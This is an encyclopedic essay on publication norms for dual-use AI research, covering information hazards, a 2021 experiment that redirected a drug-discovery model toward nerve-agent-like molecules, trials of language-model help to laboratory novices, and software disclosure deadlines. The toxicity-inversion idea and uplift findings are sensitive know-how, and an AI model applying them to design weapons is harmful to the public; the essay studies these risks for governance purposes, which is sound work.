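# Publication norms for AI research: dual-use findings in a fragmented field

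## What publication norms are and what makes research dual-use

A publication norm is a shared expectation about whether, when, how and to whom researchers disclose their results. In artificial intelligence (AI), the prevailing norm is openness. Researchers post papers online before peer review, present them at conferences and often release the code and data behind them. Some of this work can also help people commit fraud, break into computers or build weapons, and since the late 2010s some researchers have asked whether openness needs limits. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) urged researchers to rethink their norms of openness, starting with risk assessment before publication in the most sensitive technical areas.

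### Dual-use research

In export law, "dual use" refers to goods and technology with both civilian and military applications. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) recounts how the debate turned to research that might help bioterrorists after the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. The term then widened, and dual-use research came to mean research with a legitimate purpose whose results other people can also use to cause harm. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses nearly this definition for the life sciences in its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), and adds that the principles apply to other sciences too.

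In a dual-use case, the harm comes from somebody else's deliberate act, and the research itself may be ethical, safely conducted and correct. This differs from a study that experiments on people without their consent, which is unethical whatever anyone later does with the findings. It also differs from an accident, such as a pathogen escaping through a faulty seal, where the remedy is better containment. A false result can cause harm by misleading a doctor, but a recipe for a poison that does not work is no use to a poisoner. Ordinary ethics review is poorly placed to catch dual-use risks because, as Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) point out in *Thorny Roses*, it concentrates on the people a study affects directly and much less on the wider effects of the work.

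Kaffee and colleagues define dual use in research on language software as the malicious reuse of things that their makers developed without harmful intent. They exclude unintended harms, such as a translation program reproducing stereotypes about men and women. They also exclude work whose main use is harmful, such as software that predicts whether an offender will reoffend. Many people would consider that use legitimate, so what the definition covers depends heavily on who decides what the main use is. Calling research dual-use need not be an insult, but the bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones warns in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that people sometimes use the label to suggest that researchers are reckless, which tends to produce silence rather than the intended reflection.

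The harder problem is that almost any useful finding could conceivably be misused, so biologists and governments have defined a smaller category, "dual-use research of concern". The US government's 2012 definition, which the federal preparedness agency ASPR reproduces in its *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, covers life-science research reasonably expected to yield something that could be used directly to pose a significant threat, with broad consequences for public health, agriculture or national security. AI has no agreed equivalent, and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found no standard definition of a dual-use AI capability. This is partly because AI researchers often build general abilities. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) give the example of a program that can hold a convincing conversation,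 which could be used to support people or to manipulate them at scale. The research goal is the same in both cases.

### Information hazards

Publication matters because knowledge can be dangerous in itself. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a philosopher's catalogue of the ways knowledge can hurt people, defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition deliberately excludes false claims, which also do damage but, unlike an accurate blueprint, can be corrected.

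Bostrom distinguished several forms of information hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb, from which a capable reader can work out the rest. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a potent item among facts that are already public. Attackers have countless methods to choose from, and an emphatic warning can shorten their search, so "it was already on the internet" is a weaker defence than it sounds. Bostrom also noted that clumsy suppression backfires, since an adversary can infer from it that the secret is worth having. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the Thatcher government tried to ban it.

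Ovadya and Whittlestone adapted this scheme to AI and added the product hazard, which is finished software that a person with almost no skill can use to cause harm. Their version is useful because it ties each hazard to a kind of attacker. The remedies can conflict. For example, keeping quiet about telephone fraud with cloned voices keeps some criminals from getting the idea, but it also removes the public pressure that might make telephone companies stop callers from faking their numbers.

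### The parts of an AI publication

An AI result usually comes in several parts: the idea, the paper, the code, the training data, the model weights (the learned numbers that make a trained model work), sometimes a public web service, and any publicity the researchers seek. Researchers can release, delay, restrict or withhold each part separately, but people tend to argue about whether to publish as if there were only one thing to publish.

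Suppose a university group invents a method that copies a person's voice from a short recording. Translators could use it to dub speakers in their own voices, and editors could use it to repair a damaged interview recording. But a scammer could also use it to call someone's parents and impersonate their child.

If the group announces only that it can clone voices, rival laboratories learn that the problem is soluble, and banks and swindlers learn that a familiar voice no longer proves identity. If it publishes the paper, specialists can judge the method and rebuild it, but a gang without an engineer would gain little. Releasing the code removes the guesswork of rebuilding the method, though users still need recordings and computing power. Releasing the training data lets critics check whether the method fails on some accents, but it also exposes the people whose voices are in the data.

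Releasing the weights makes a much bigger difference. It removes the cost of training, so a small university can study the model, and a criminal can run it on a private machine with no safeguards or oversight. A hosted service reaches far more people, including those with no technical skill, but the group keeps control of it and can demand proof of consent, keep records and cut off abusers. The company Lyrebird, for instance, made users speak particular phrases, which made it harder to clone someone's voice from a stray recording. Outside researchers gain less from a service because they cannot examine the model itself. Publicity increases the effects of the other parts of a release, for telephone companies as well as swindlers.

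The group can also choose when to release its work and to whom, and Ovadya and Whittlestone discuss these choices at length. It could publish the paper immediately and schedule the weights for release six months later, giving others time to build detectors. It could review the risk every two months, or wait until another laboratory reproduces the result. Under staged release, it would release weaker versions first and watch for misuse between steps. Under managed access, it would let approved people, perhaps those who build detectors, use the model under conditions. Computer security has a related practice called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public.

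The example is close to reality. Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2*, a hosted model, copies a voice from a clip of 10 to 60 seconds. Microsoft had released an earlier model, *VibeVoice* (2025), more openly. It published the code for this model, which turns text into up to 90 minutes of speech, on 25 August 2025. On 5 September it announced that it had removed the code after discovering uses at odds with the stated purpose, but other people had already made copies, which stayed online. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an access ratchet, meaning that wider access to a technology generally does not narrow again. The research accompanying *VibeVoice* still went on to ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference.

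### Why the field values openness

The habit of sharing has deep roots. The sociologist Robert Merton listed the open sharing of findings among the norms of science in 1942, and Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes how mainstream AI turned that ideal into practice through public benchmarks, code release and reproducibility checklists. The habit has also grown stronger. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Among empirical papers, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. (They counted a link to code as sharing, whether or not the code was complete.)

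The clearest benefit of open publication is that others can check the work. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat 30 highly cited studies, allowing up to 40 hours for each, but had to drop eight because they couldn't get the data or hardware. They reproduced, at least in part, six of the seven studies that came with code and data, but only five of the 15 that came with data alone. The samples are small, but the gap is large. Whether the code was tidy or well documented made no difference, as long as it was available.

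Ease of reproduction is also one of the factors that Ovadya and Whittlestone list when they ask whether an adversary could use a new capability. Code that saves researchers weeks of guesswork presumably saves an adversary the same time.

Openness also spreads the ability to do research. Scholars at poorer universities and in the Global South often depend on older models or restricted free versions of commercial ones, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders also cannot easily verify claims that rest on a closed system. Caution is not the only reason to close a system. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes how OpenAI and much of the industry began to keep weights and training methods secret from GPT-3 onwards, and some observers noticed that this secrecy began just as the models became commercially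 valuable. Most "open" models are released as weights only, without the training data or code. A norm of restraint therefore has to guard against companies that cite public safety to protect trade secrets.

### Five questions about changing the norm

The argument over openness became heated in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. Later that year, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) examined what the two camps disagreed about in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*. They suggested that although some people hold openness as a fundamental value, most of the disagreement comes from differing beliefs about facts.

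One such belief concerns the size of the risks, including those of restriction, which can leave control of AI to a few rich laboratories and countries. Another concerns whether restriction works. If the incentive is strong, somebody else will publish anyway, but even a short delay may give defenders time to prepare. Much depends on whether a published result helps attackers or defenders more (the offence–defence balance of knowledge). People also disagree about how soon far more capable systems will arrive. Those who expect them soon have reason to build procedures before they are strictly necessary, while others will see the procedures as mostly paperwork.

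Whittlestone and Ovadya did not say which research to withhold. They argued that any serious rethinking of norms must answer five questions:

1. What options are there for releasing research?
2. Under what circumstances should researchers use each option?
3. What process should govern the choice?
4. Who should take part in it?
5. Who should manage and pay for all of this?

The options for which parts to release, when and to whom largely answer the first question. The other questions concern judgement, authority and money, and on these AI started well behind biology and computer security. In biology, specialist bodies sort microorganisms by risk, and in computer security, coordination centres handle reports of flaws. In AI, the notable early answer came from a single company, Google, which stated in 2019 that it reviews research for possible abuse before sharing it. Proposals for the wider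 field were still arriving in 2026, when Navaie proposed four levels of disclosure and a procedure for ruling on information hazards.

### Norms, laws and company policies

Google's review is a policy rather than a norm. It binds Google's staff, and Google can change it on its own. Governments can also replace their official rules. On 20 July 2026, the White House science office approved a new policy on high-risk life-science research to replace the 2024 one, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Norms, by contrast, are informal rules that arise unplanned from people's interactions and that nobody can simply amend like a law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011).

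Sanctions and upbringing partly explain why people comply with norms, but personal conviction is an unreliable guide to conduct. In an influential account, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people prefer to follow a norm provided they expect others to follow it and believe others think they ought to. Openness in AI seems to meet both conditions. Coakley and colleagues found that sharing was already rising before conferences introduced their checklists, and they found no evidence that the checklists sped it up overall.

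Restraint has far less support. When Kaffee and colleagues surveyed language researchers in 2022, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their work and 46% thought about it often or always, but nearly a third took no steps to prevent misuse. Only 48 people completed the survey, most of them in Europe and North America, and they may well have cared more about the issue than average. There is a similar gap in research on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, where the danger is plain. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) found that 57% of the papers it examined acknowledged dual use, 15% reported a specific countermeasure and half released their code or prompts. Biology has decades more practice but is not uniformly better. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) notes that there is still no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits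 of such work, and that journals screen manuscripts voluntarily and unevenly.

AI research has a strong norm of sharing and, at best, the beginnings of a norm of restraint. Whether restraint can and should grow depends on how harmless work becomes harmful in practice, and on what physicists, biologists and cryptographers achieved when they tried to withhold results. It also depends on the field's structure, which makes a common rule hard to reach because the work is split among universities, companies, states and developers who give their models away.

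## How harmless AI research turns harmful: the drug-discovery model of 2021

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses machine learning to search for new medicines. One of its programs invents molecules. Other models predict how well each molecule would act on a disease and how toxic it would be, and the program uses those predictions to avoid toxic ones. In 2021 the organisers of Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference, invited the company to speak about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. Scientists and arms-control officials meet there every two years to discuss whether advances in chemistry and biology threaten the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons.

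The company's researchers had never considered that their work could be misused, even though they had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins. As an experiment for their talk, they reversed one part of the program's goal so that it rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it.

In less than six hours on the company's own server, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included one of the most toxic nerve agents ever developed and many other known chemical weapons, which the researchers identified by looking up the structures in public databases. The training data contained none of these nerve agents. Many of the other molecules were new, and the company's models predicted they would be more toxic than the known agents.

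Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022, with the security scholar Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi of the Swiss government laboratory that co-hosts the conference. They also briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

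The authors published the principle, the time it took and the number of molecules. They withheld the new structures and the details of the method, although the journal's reviewers could see the details. In Bostrom's terms, they published the idea hazard and withheld the data hazard. They could hardly have withheld the idea, because it fits in a sentence and the warning depended on it. Withholding the rest would probably not delay anyone for long, because the company had trained its models on public data and its generator resembled software that anyone could download. The authors recommended that others offer such models as hosted services, with code and data available on request, and said the company would restrict access to its own models.

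### What the experiment showed

Nobody made any of the molecules, and the team did not check whether a chemist could. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, an October 2026 review of computational drug design, correctly says that the experiment showed how easily a drug-design program can be redirected but did not establish whether the new molecules are toxic.

Some of the 40,000 molecules may be harmless, unstable or impossible to make. A program that searches for the highest score tends to find molecules that the scoring model gets wrong, and such models are usually least reliable on molecules unlike those they were trained on. The new molecules were very different from the pesticides, pollutants and drugs that made up most of the toxicity data.

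The known weapons on the list are better evidence, because their toxicity is not in doubt. They suggest that the search was moving toward molecules that are actually toxic, although rediscovering them is less surprising given that the team was looking for nerve agents from the start.

### Five routes from harmless to harmful

In the drug case, the researchers used a measure of harm as a target. Software needs a way to recognise whatever it is meant to avoid, and a score that ranks molecules from safest to most toxic can be used to find molecules at either extreme. Urbina and his co-authors pointed out that every improvement in predicting toxicity for the sake of patients also improves the search for poisons. The same problem exists outside chemistry, where a program that flags abusive posts could also pick out the most wounding of a thousand machine-written insults. *Censoring chemical data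 to mitigate dual use risk*, published in July 2026, proposes censoring some of the data used to train chemical models, since the modelling tools are already open to anyone with a computer and basic coding skills.

A general method can also move to a new domain. Early image generators made small, blurry pictures of things like handwritten digits, and a reviewer would have had little reason to think about fraud. Later researchers improved the methods and applied them to faces. Other people then used them to put the faces of real women into pornography, or to pose as company executives on video calls. Each move needed new pictures and more computing power, but the idea stayed much the same. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* notes a similar risk in biology, where a model that designs antibodies against influenza could also be misused on the virus itself.

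Sometimes a capability stays the same but takes less skill to use. Swapping a face into a video once required some programming and a good graphics card, but later required only a phone app and a photograph. Specialist scientific software may also be getting easier to use. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study for the research institute RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) could take the first steps in operating specialist biology tools on a user's behalf. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* calls this a de-skilling effect. People who build such tools commonly assume that only specialists will ever manage to use them, and this effect undermines that assumption.

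Harmless results can also become harmful when combined. Suppose one group publishes a better speech recogniser, another a model that chats fluently and a third a method for cloning voices. Reviewers could reasonably approve all three papers, yet someone could combine the methods into a program that telephones thousands of people in the voice of a relative and answers their questions. The drug experiment also combined separate parts: a public database, a molecule generator and a toxicity predictor.

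The last route begins with defensive research. Researchers who test a detector of fake faces usually report which fakes it missed, because its developers need to know. Forgers can use the same list. If the detector is public, a forger can also run every fake through it and keep only those that pass. Urbina and his colleagues were doing defensive work too, and attackers and defenders could learn the same thing from their warning.

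### Why authors and reviewers miss them

Most of these changes are made after publication, by other people. A reviewer checking whether a toxicity model is accurate has no particular reason to consider how it could be used to design toxic molecules. Reviewers also judge one paper at a time, so they are unlikely to notice a danger that arises only when three papers are combined. They usually work in the same field as the authors and may know nothing about chemical weapons, while arms-control experts seldom review machine-learning papers.

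Urbina and his co-authors acknowledged that they had overlooked the potential for misuse. They associated security risks with people who handle pathogens or toxic chemicals, whereas they worked on computers. Their training had not covered misuse, and nothing in machine-learning research required them to consider it. When people in their field discussed the social effects of AI, they talked mainly about safety, privacy, discrimination and crime.

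Other speakers at the conference had similar experiences, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* by Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), who work at the two institutions that run the meetings. They describe researchers who focus on their projects' benefits and so overlook the dual use, and they conclude that lack of awareness is often a bigger problem than bad intentions. Just hearing the question "What harm could your research do?" led many participants to rethink their work.

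Asking the question takes little effort, and in the drug case, asking it while preparing a single talk revealed a danger that decades of experience had not. It also produces false alarms. Brackmann and colleagues recall early fears that 3D printing would let people make weapons equipment at home and so escape export controls, but the technology has not developed that way so far. A worrying answer is a reason to investigate further, with people who know how weapons are made and used as well as people who know the software.

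### Is making the weapon the hard part?

Many chemists and biologists were less impressed by the drug experiment than the press was. To turn a predicted molecule into a weapon, somebody would have to choose one of the 40,000, make it without poisoning themselves, and deliver it to its victims. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", given how many such weapons already exist. Brackmann and colleagues, who include Invernizzi, who co-wrote the original article, called the experiment a wake-up call but similarly argued that an attacker would find it easier to make an older agent than a new molecule, because methods for making the older agents are known and partly published.

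Urbina and his co-authors anticipated some of this objection, noting that hundreds of companies make chemicals to order under weak regulation and that laboratories were becoming more automated. But they offered no evidence that a malicious customer would succeed. The objection is therefore largely right about the 2021 result. The program made candidate poisons easier to find, but a lack of candidates was not what had held poisoners back. New molecules might matter more to inspectors, because the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification measures rely on lists of known chemicals, even though the treaty bans any toxic chemical used as a weapon, including new ones.

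In biology, the same objection is usually called tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up at the bench and struggle to write down. Researchers can test this version, because a language model might coach a beginner through the work in a way that a textbook can't.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems and found that those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The study covered several models, all from before its publication in February 2026. But the gain started from a low base. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* puts accuracy at about 5% without the models and 17% with them. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not using them to their full ability.

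### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence from a real laboratory is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Their only training was in laboratory safety and, for four hours, in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and language models.

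The second group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These were mainly Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the final weeks. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, so participants probably got more help than the public would have.

The main measure was completion of the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models completed them (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. The group with models did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, and got there about six days sooner, although the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. They also generally got further through the tasks,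 with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the central tasks. The trial does make a very large effect from these models unlikely. It also supports the view that laboratory work is hard, but some tasks are harder than others. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, even though the researchers had expected this task to depend on mentoring. Participants in both groups rated YouTube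 as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because some techniques are easier to copy than to describe.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, some tasks were simpler than in real life, and nobody had to join the steps into one working process. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* suggests how much these obstacles might matter. Forecasters considered a hypothetical future version of the trial in which models made novices five times as successful, and they associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is their opinion, and they had overestimated how many people would finish the original trial, predicting 27% with models and 12% without.

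### Bad advice and better models

Participants did not fail only because they lacked manual skill. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, concentrated on how participants chose materials and a method for the DNA task, which requires no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 participants who requested materials as choosing correctly, but many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 went into their final attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

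That puts the laboratory success rate as high as 41% for people with a workable plan. The figure somewhat overstates novices' ability, since those who chose correctly may have been more able in other ways. It still weakens the argument that practical skill is a fixed barrier, because bad advice caused some of the failures that looked like poor technique. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly phrased questions better. However, their evidence concerns the quality of advice, and they describe a laboratory trial with more advanced models as future work.

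Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in another SecureBio article, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, published in October 2026. They complain that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure that nobody has seen before. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without, while the judgement to solve novel problems takes years. As evidence, they cite the large numbers of students and amateurs who acquire basic skills. The distinction is useful, but most students have teachers, and the participants who worked without one in 2025 mostly failed to complete the central tasks. The two sides mainly disagree about how often a dangerous project would run into problems that call for expert judgement, and how reassuring this is depends on the answer.

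Newer models also remain weak in judgement. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, took 20 decisions from real laboratory records and asked AI agents to choose the next experiment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria, and three other models did worse. The test is small and comes from a start-up. It also compares each answer with what one laboratory did, so it may penalise sensible alternatives. One-sentence hints showed that the agents already had much of the knowledge they needed, but a novice, unlike an expert, wouldn't know what hint to give. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tested nine models including Claude Opus and GPT versions, the models similarly reasoned comparatively well from experimental evidence to a conclusion, but did worse when they had to guess which approach an expert would consider best.

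Neither benchmark had people do laboratory work, and the studies that do are slow. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. The results appeared six months after the last session, by which time companies had released newer models. The evidence on the strongest models of late 2026 therefore shows only that they give better advice on paper and still have weak judgement. Nobody yet knows how far a novice would get with them.

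### Skilled attackers and harms that need no laboratory

Much of this debate assumes that the attacker is a beginner, as do many security experts. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of more than 100 such experts, in which 70% thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They named its help to less-skilled groups and states as the chief threat. The paper also reports a disclosure from Anthropic that suggests that skilled users are also a concern. The company said it had disrupted five cases between December and August in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Anthropic did not take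 the cases as a sign of an imminent threat, but it linked significant dual-use research to states of concern that routinely evade its controls.

The trial of novices is weak evidence of what people like these could gain, because they already have laboratories and trained staff. A better list of candidates might also be useful to a team that can already make and test molecules.

The objection also depends on the kind of harm. A chemical or biological weapon has to be physically made, and its maker may fail, have an accident or be caught by the police before using it. A fake video or a program that breaks into computers doesn't require physical production. Someone who downloads working face-swapping code has most of what they need to impersonate a colleague that afternoon.

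## When publishing helps defenders: software flaws and a way to weigh disclosure

Software flaws also let people do harm without a laboratory. Even so, security researchers publish details of thousands of them every year, and most believe this makes computers safer. AI researchers who favour openness often borrow their arguments, so it matters why publication helps in software and whether the same reasons apply elsewhere.

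A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the developers did not intend, such as read private files. The developers fix it by writing a patch, a change to the code that users then install.

### From secrecy to deadlines

In the early years, people who found a flaw usually told only the software's maker, or a coordination centre such as CERT, which opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. Makers had little reason to hurry a fix, because their customers did not know about the flaw. Some frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, publishing everything at once, sometimes with a working attack. Many of them used Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993. Full disclosure shamed companies into action, but attackers often learned of a flaw before anyone could fix it. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called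 the practice "information anarchy".

Coordinated disclosure was the compromise. In its original form, the software's maker decided how long the finder of a flaw had to wait before telling the public, because any publication before a patch was thought to expose users needlessly. Google's researchers worked this way for more than a decade, according to Project Zero (2019), the company's team that finds flaws in widely used software. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came.

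Project Zero, which Google founded in 2014, set a policy of publishing the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, even if there was no patch. By July 2025 it had reported 2,131 flaws under this rule, and only 95 had become public without a patch. It rarely made exceptions. The best known was for Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that it kept private for 216 days.

From 2021, Project Zero also gave users time to install patches. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a software maker released a patch within 90 days, the team waited 30 days after the patch before publishing the details. For example, if the maker patched a flaw on day 83, the team published the details on day 113.

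That rule lasted until 13 November 2026, when Silvanovich (2026) announced its replacement in *Policy and Disclosure*, calling the old timeline "clearly insufficient" now that language models help attackers find and exploit flaws. Project Zero will now publish after 90 days whether or not a patch exists (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). A maker that patches on day 83 therefore gets one week before publication instead of the previous month. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*).

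Three days after Silvanovich's announcement, Anthropic cut its own limit from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The change applies to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. The two policies differ on what happens after a patch. Anthropic will generally still wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Silvanovich thinks such a wait no longer means much, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately.

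### Why publication usually works for software

Publishing a flaw helps defenders only under certain conditions. One is that attackers would find the flaw anyway, so keeping it secret would not protect anyone for long. Project Zero cannot tell whether an attacker already knew about a particular flaw, but it believes attackers do often enough to plan for it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) also point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that software contains a constant supply of flaws, and that finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

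A fix must also be possible, as it usually is with software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and a good patch removes the flaw completely.

The fix then has to reach people quickly. A company can repair its own website at once, and many programs update themselves.

The last condition failed in a 2003 case. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, published a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels and offices use, and acknowledged that there was no simple and complete remedy short of replacing the system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. His disclosure was normal by the standards of computer security, but locks can't be fixed by sending out an update, as software can.

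Deadlines also put pressure on software makers. Project Zero reports that one company responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are the team's own observations, without a comparison group, so other changes in the industry may explain part of the improvement. Still, the team had tried working without deadlines for ten years and found that this worked less well.

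### Weighing attackers against defenders

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then governance researchers at Oxford, wrote their paper after the dispute over OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2. They noticed that both sides had borrowed terms from computer security and assumed that the field's conclusions also applied to AI. They listed factors for judging whether a publication would help attackers or defenders more. The list covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it, so a publication that does more harm than good by this measure might still be worthwhile for its contribution to science or medicine.

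How much a publication helps attackers depends largely on counterfactual possession, the chance that they would get the knowledge without it. They might discover it themselves or learn it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A foreign intelligence service may well be able to rebuild a method from scratch, but most fraudsters cannot.

The other factor is whether attackers can absorb and apply what they read. They have to notice the work and understand it, and it has to contain all or most of what an attack requires. Project Zero defended publishing unpatched flaws by arguing that its reports typically covered one part of a longer attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could usually have found another way in. Some defensive knowledge also helps attackers, as when a forger studies how a detector works.

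Given these factors, publication most helps attackers who can apply the result but could not have discovered it. More skilled attackers don't need the publication, and less skilled ones can't use it. Shevlane and Dafoe say the attackers in between are in a "Goldilocks zone".

The size of this zone depends on what researchers publish. If only a few of the world's best scientists could have had an idea, even very capable attackers gain from reading it. If a result comes with code that anyone can run, the zone extends to people with almost no skill. Each part of an AI publication therefore has its own zone. The insight matters most to skilled attackers, the code to less skilled ones, and the weights to those who can't afford to train a model.

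The value of publishing to defenders also depends on whether they would have the knowledge without publication. A warning is valuable if they might have overlooked the danger among many others, but redundant if the misuse is obvious. Large technology companies often have to build the defences, and because they employ many AI researchers, they may be the most likely to have found the result themselves. For publication to help, defenders must also be able to understand and use the work, and it must lead enough additional people to look for a solution.

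The remaining questions concern the solution. A superficial change may be enough, or the weakness may be built into the system. Defenders may be able to detect an attack but not stop it. Even a good solution can be hard to spread if millions of people have to act, or if they have to give up something they value. Shevlane and Dafoe add that the greater the potential harm, the more these factors matter, whether they favor disclosure or weigh against it.

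Shevlane and Dafoe expected disclosure to be less beneficial for AI research than for software flaws because so much AI imitates people. In 2019 criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful, very old and impossible to patch. Software that detects fake voices might help, but using it widely could mean monitoring calls, paying for a lot of computing and interrupting honest conversations with false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They based this on reasoning and analogy rather than measurement, so their list of factors is more useful than their conclusion about the field.

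### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe tell authors to ignore this argument and suggest they ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

A group deciding whether to publish should count the chance that an attacker will discover the result independently, but not the chance that another research group will publish it, because other groups might follow a publication norm and an attacker will not. Suppose ten groups are close to the same voice-cloning method, and all of them would prefer to wait until banks have prepared. If each publishes because it expects the other nine to, the method comes out immediately, and their predictions come true only because they all acted on them.

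The advice works less well when few others will follow the rule. If three of the ten groups hold back and the other seven publish, the method still becomes public at about the same time. The three lose the credit and the chance to publish it in a safer form, perhaps with a detector and without the weights. It seems reasonable for them to consider what the other seven will do.

A better version would separate the groups a norm could reach from those it could not. Researchers who attend the same conferences and ask the same question should not cite one another as a reason to publish. For this purpose, a company or foreign laboratory that will publish regardless is more like the attacker who will discover the result anyway. Even then, a group should ask when the other will publish, because three months may be enough to warn the banks. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is therefore a good way to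 decide which norm to support, but it cannot settle what a group should do before that norm exists.

### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues examined large models whose weights anyone can download. They argued that critics should measure such a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. An assessor would identify a specific threat, establish how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and then look for evidence that the model makes it worse. The assessor would also consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, and state any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to assess marginal risk for several threats, including cyberattacks and biological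 weapons.

The comparison prevents the common mistake of showing that a model can produce something dangerous without checking whether a search engine can too. The 2025 trial of laboratory novices gave half the participants the internet alone to avoid this mistake.

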